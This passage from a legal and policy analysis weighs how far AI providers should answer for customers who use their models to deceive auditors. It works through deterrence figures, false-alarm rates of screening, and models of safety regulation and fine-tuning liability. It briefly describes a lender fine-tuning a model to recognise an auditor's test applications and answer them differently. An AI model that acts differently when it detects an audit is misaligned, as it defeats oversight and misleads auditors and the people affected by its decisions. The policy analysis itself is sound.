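The result depends on the chance of discovery being above 50%. With this auditor, the screening has to catch at least 44% of deceptions to achieve that. Fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the outcome:

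| Situation | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Does deception pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 10% | $0.20 million | Yes |
| Auditor, plus screening that catches 60% | 64% | $1.28 million | No |
| Screening catches only 40% | 46% | $0.92 million | Yes |
| Provider reports only half the deceivers it catches | 37% | $0.74 million | Yes |
| Deployer has only $1.5 million | 64% | $0.96 million | Yes |
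| Deployer switches to a downloaded model | 10% | $0.20 million | Yes |

Whether the two checks are independent matters less than whether somebody acts on what the software finds. Even if the screening caught every case that the auditor would have caught anyway, the chance of discovery would be 60%, and the expected penalty of $1.2 million would still exceed the $1 million gain. But if the provider only closes the account, the deployer can switch to another provider and keep the $1 million.

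The same screening can flag far more honest customers than deceivers. Suppose the provider has 10,000 customers, 10 of whom are deceiving an auditor, and the software flags 6 of those 10 but also 1% of the honest customers. It would then flag about 100 honest customers, roughly 94% of everyone it flags. That percentage rises as more deceivers are deterred. If 8 of the 10 gave up, the software would flag about one deceiver and still about 100 honest customers.

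A lower error rate would help. If the software wrongly flagged one honest customer in 1,000, it would raise about 10 false alarms for every 6 deceivers it caught. Screening a smaller, riskier group would also help. If a provider screened only 500 customers who fine-tune models for lending decisions, and 5 of them were deceivers, the software would flag 3 deceivers and about 5 honest firms even at its original error rate.

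The provider could also have people review the flags. If reviewers cleared 95% of the honest customers and 10% of the deceivers, about 5 honest customers and 5 deceivers would remain. The chance of discovery would fall only to about 59%, and the expected penalty of $1.17 million would still exceed the gain.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to a flag. If asking a flagged customer for an explanation costs the provider and customer a combined $500, asking all 106 costs $53,000. If the provider closed every flagged account, at a cost of $100,000 to each honest customer, the false alarms would cost $10 million, as much as all ten deceptions were worth to the deceivers.

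### How a rule on one firm changes the other

A legislature could put all the duties on the businesses that use AI models rather than on the providers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can go wrong. They analyze a game between a provider and a specialist, a firm that adapts the provider's model to a particular use. First, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share the revenue. Finally, the provider invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much more to add.

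In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call it *a* when the model leaves the provider and *b* when the finished product goes on sale. The product earns revenue equal to *b*, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and either firm can walk away if it would lose money. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

- **Provider:** ½*b* − *a*²
- **Specialist:** ½*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

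With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, final safety falls to 0.49, slightly below what the firms were already achieving. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it adds nothing and raises its own profit to 0.245. The specialist does all the work for a profit of about 0.005.

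The loss is small here, but it grows with the provider's share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs take this form and both firms get some of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

Rules on both firms can do much better. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, final safety doubles to 1.0 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue from it, so without rules each stops too early. The rules benefit both firms by guaranteeing to each that the other will do its part. The same two effects appeared when Laufer and colleagues simulated almost 50,000 games in which the firms also invested in performance.

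This is a reasonable argument against regulating only the lender, but it concerns investment in safety, not lying. In the model, safer products earn more and nobody breaks the rules. In audit deception, the lender only pretends to meet the requirement. A simple extension of the model suggests that the provider's reliance on the rule could then be quite harmful. If the provider adds nothing because it expects the specialist to comply, and the specialist fakes compliance, the specialist would choose to add only 0.25, and actual safety would be half what it was with no rule.

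### Two proposals on fine-tuning

Williams and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three approaches to businesses that modify other firms' models: regulating those businesses directly, making the original developers limit what the businesses can do, and relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. They recommend voluntary guidance for both the developers and the modifiers. They also recommend that any regulation of the developers cover the risks of modification, and that governments regulate the modifiers only if those measures prove insufficient.

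Their main reason is that a regulator can supervise a few large developers much more easily than the numerous, varied and often small organisations that modify models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

Possible duties for original developers include vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and cutting off anyone who makes a prohibited change. One such rule would block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the computing power used to train the original model, unless the developer carries out extra checks. The lender in the running example used about 0.0002%, so this limit would not affect it. Monitoring the contents of the training files would be far more useful.

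If governments eventually regulated businesses that modify models, Williams and colleagues would apply the rules to those that knowingly make significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, or have other reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These businesses would have to register and show that the modified model was safe enough. The rules might well not cover the lender, because it can teach a model to recognise an auditor's test applications without touching the provider's safeguards, and one unfair lender is a much smaller danger than those that concern Williams and colleagues, such as help with biological weapons.

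Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, starts from the opposite end of the chain. Zhang objects that liability law treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, when it actually changes what the model does and what risks it carries. The article calls this "capability reconfiguration" and proposes five rules:

- Liability follows the ability to control the model.
- A duty of care lasts throughout the fine-tuning process and adapts as circumstances change.
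- Liability for the training data is a separate matter.
- An objective test determines whether someone should have foreseen the model's new capabilities.
- Firms must disclose risks and keep records.

Under these rules the lender would bear most of the responsibility for the altered credit model, because it chose the training examples. A provider that trains and hosts the altered model also has some control over it and might share the liability, while a provider that published open weights has very little control. The objective test would make it harder for a provider to excuse itself by saying that nobody had read the training file. If the duty to keep records covered fine-tuning services, it would also stop a dishonest customer from deleting the evidence.

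The two proposals are compatible. Williams and colleagues would have the provider look for dangerous changes before they do harm, while Zhang mainly addresses who is responsible for them afterwards. For audit deception, Zhang's approach identifies the right culprit, but only after somebody discovers the deception, which monitoring by the provider makes more likely. Neither proposal is aimed at a customer who simply asks a hosted model for a false letter.

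### Ranking the options

Legislators have four main options. They could hold providers liable only for fault, which means knowingly helping with the deception or deliberately avoiding learning of it. They could also require providers to act on warning signs, or go further and require them to screen customers for such signs. The fourth option is strict liability. A duty to act on warning signs looks best, followed by liability only for fault, a general duty to screen, and strict liability.

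Under **strict liability**, victims would get paid, and courts wouldn't have to decide how careful the provider had been, which Spier and Van Loo consider difficult for a non-specialist judge. But it could discourage providers from looking for deception. Suppose each of the ten deceptions in the worked example causes $3 million of harm that the deployer can't pay for. If the provider doesn't screen, the auditor exposes one of them and the provider pays $3 million. If the provider screens but finds deceptions only after the damage is done, an average of 6.4 come to light and it pays $19.2 million. Kraakman credits the law professor Jennifer Arlen with identifying this problem in cases where companies are liable for their employees' crimes.

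The law could reduce the problem by barring claimants from using a provider's own monitoring against it, or by limiting the damages it pays. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposed strict liability for accountants, banks and other gatekeepers in securities fraud, but would let each one agree in advance to pay only a stated percentage of the damages. That suits an investment bank negotiating one large deal, but a provider would probably find it harder to set a sensible percentage for each of 10,000 customers it barely knows.

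**A general duty to screen** would raise the chance of discovering deception, but it would also produce about 100 false alarms for every 6 deceivers, and customers could still avoid it by switching to open-weight models. It would rank second if it covered only fine-tuning and custom engineering for consequential decisions, where providers have more to inspect and would disturb fewer customers.

**Fault-only liability** avoids most of these drawbacks and is close to current law. But a provider can avoid liability by learning as little as possible about what its customers do. Spier and Van Loo similarly criticise early internet cases because courts put great weight on whether a service had edited its users' posts, which gave services a reason not to edit anything.

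**A duty to act on warning signs** would require a provider to respond when it receives specific evidence about a customer. For example, an employee might read a suspicious prompt, or an auditor might report that a lender's answers don't match its records. The provider would have to ask the customer for an explanation, preserve the relevant files, and stop the work if the explanation was poor. This costs much less than screening every customer. Spier and Van Loo suggest a notice requirement where a platform would find the harm particularly hard to detect on its own, which is usually true of false letters.

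A provider could still try to avoid warnings by monitoring nothing. But it couldn't avoid letters from auditors and regulators, and a narrow duty to screen training files would cover the cases where it has the most information.

The harder question is whether the provider should also have to report its suspicions. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on the rules against money laundering. Lawyers, banks and accountants would have to tell a regulator about any client they suspected. In return, they would be immune from claims arising from what they reported, as long as they continued to act in good faith. They would have less reason to avoid learning about wrongdoing, because they would have to report even a suspicion.

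Tuch thinks the immunity would be difficult to get right. If it is narrow, reporting is an extra burden and may even increase the gatekeeper's liability, since the report proves that it noticed something wrong. A broad immunity lets a gatekeeper escape liability just by filing a report. An AI provider might then forward all 106 flags to a regulator and keep serving all 106 customers. It would be safer to give immunity only to providers that also asked for an explanation and acted on the answer.

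Tuch supports the proposal despite these doubts, and would extend it by encouraging gatekeepers to share information, since they may not suspect anything until they share it. Sharing could help expose audit deception because the auditor has the lender's answers but can't see how the lender trained its model, while the provider may have the training files but doesn't know what the lender told the auditor.
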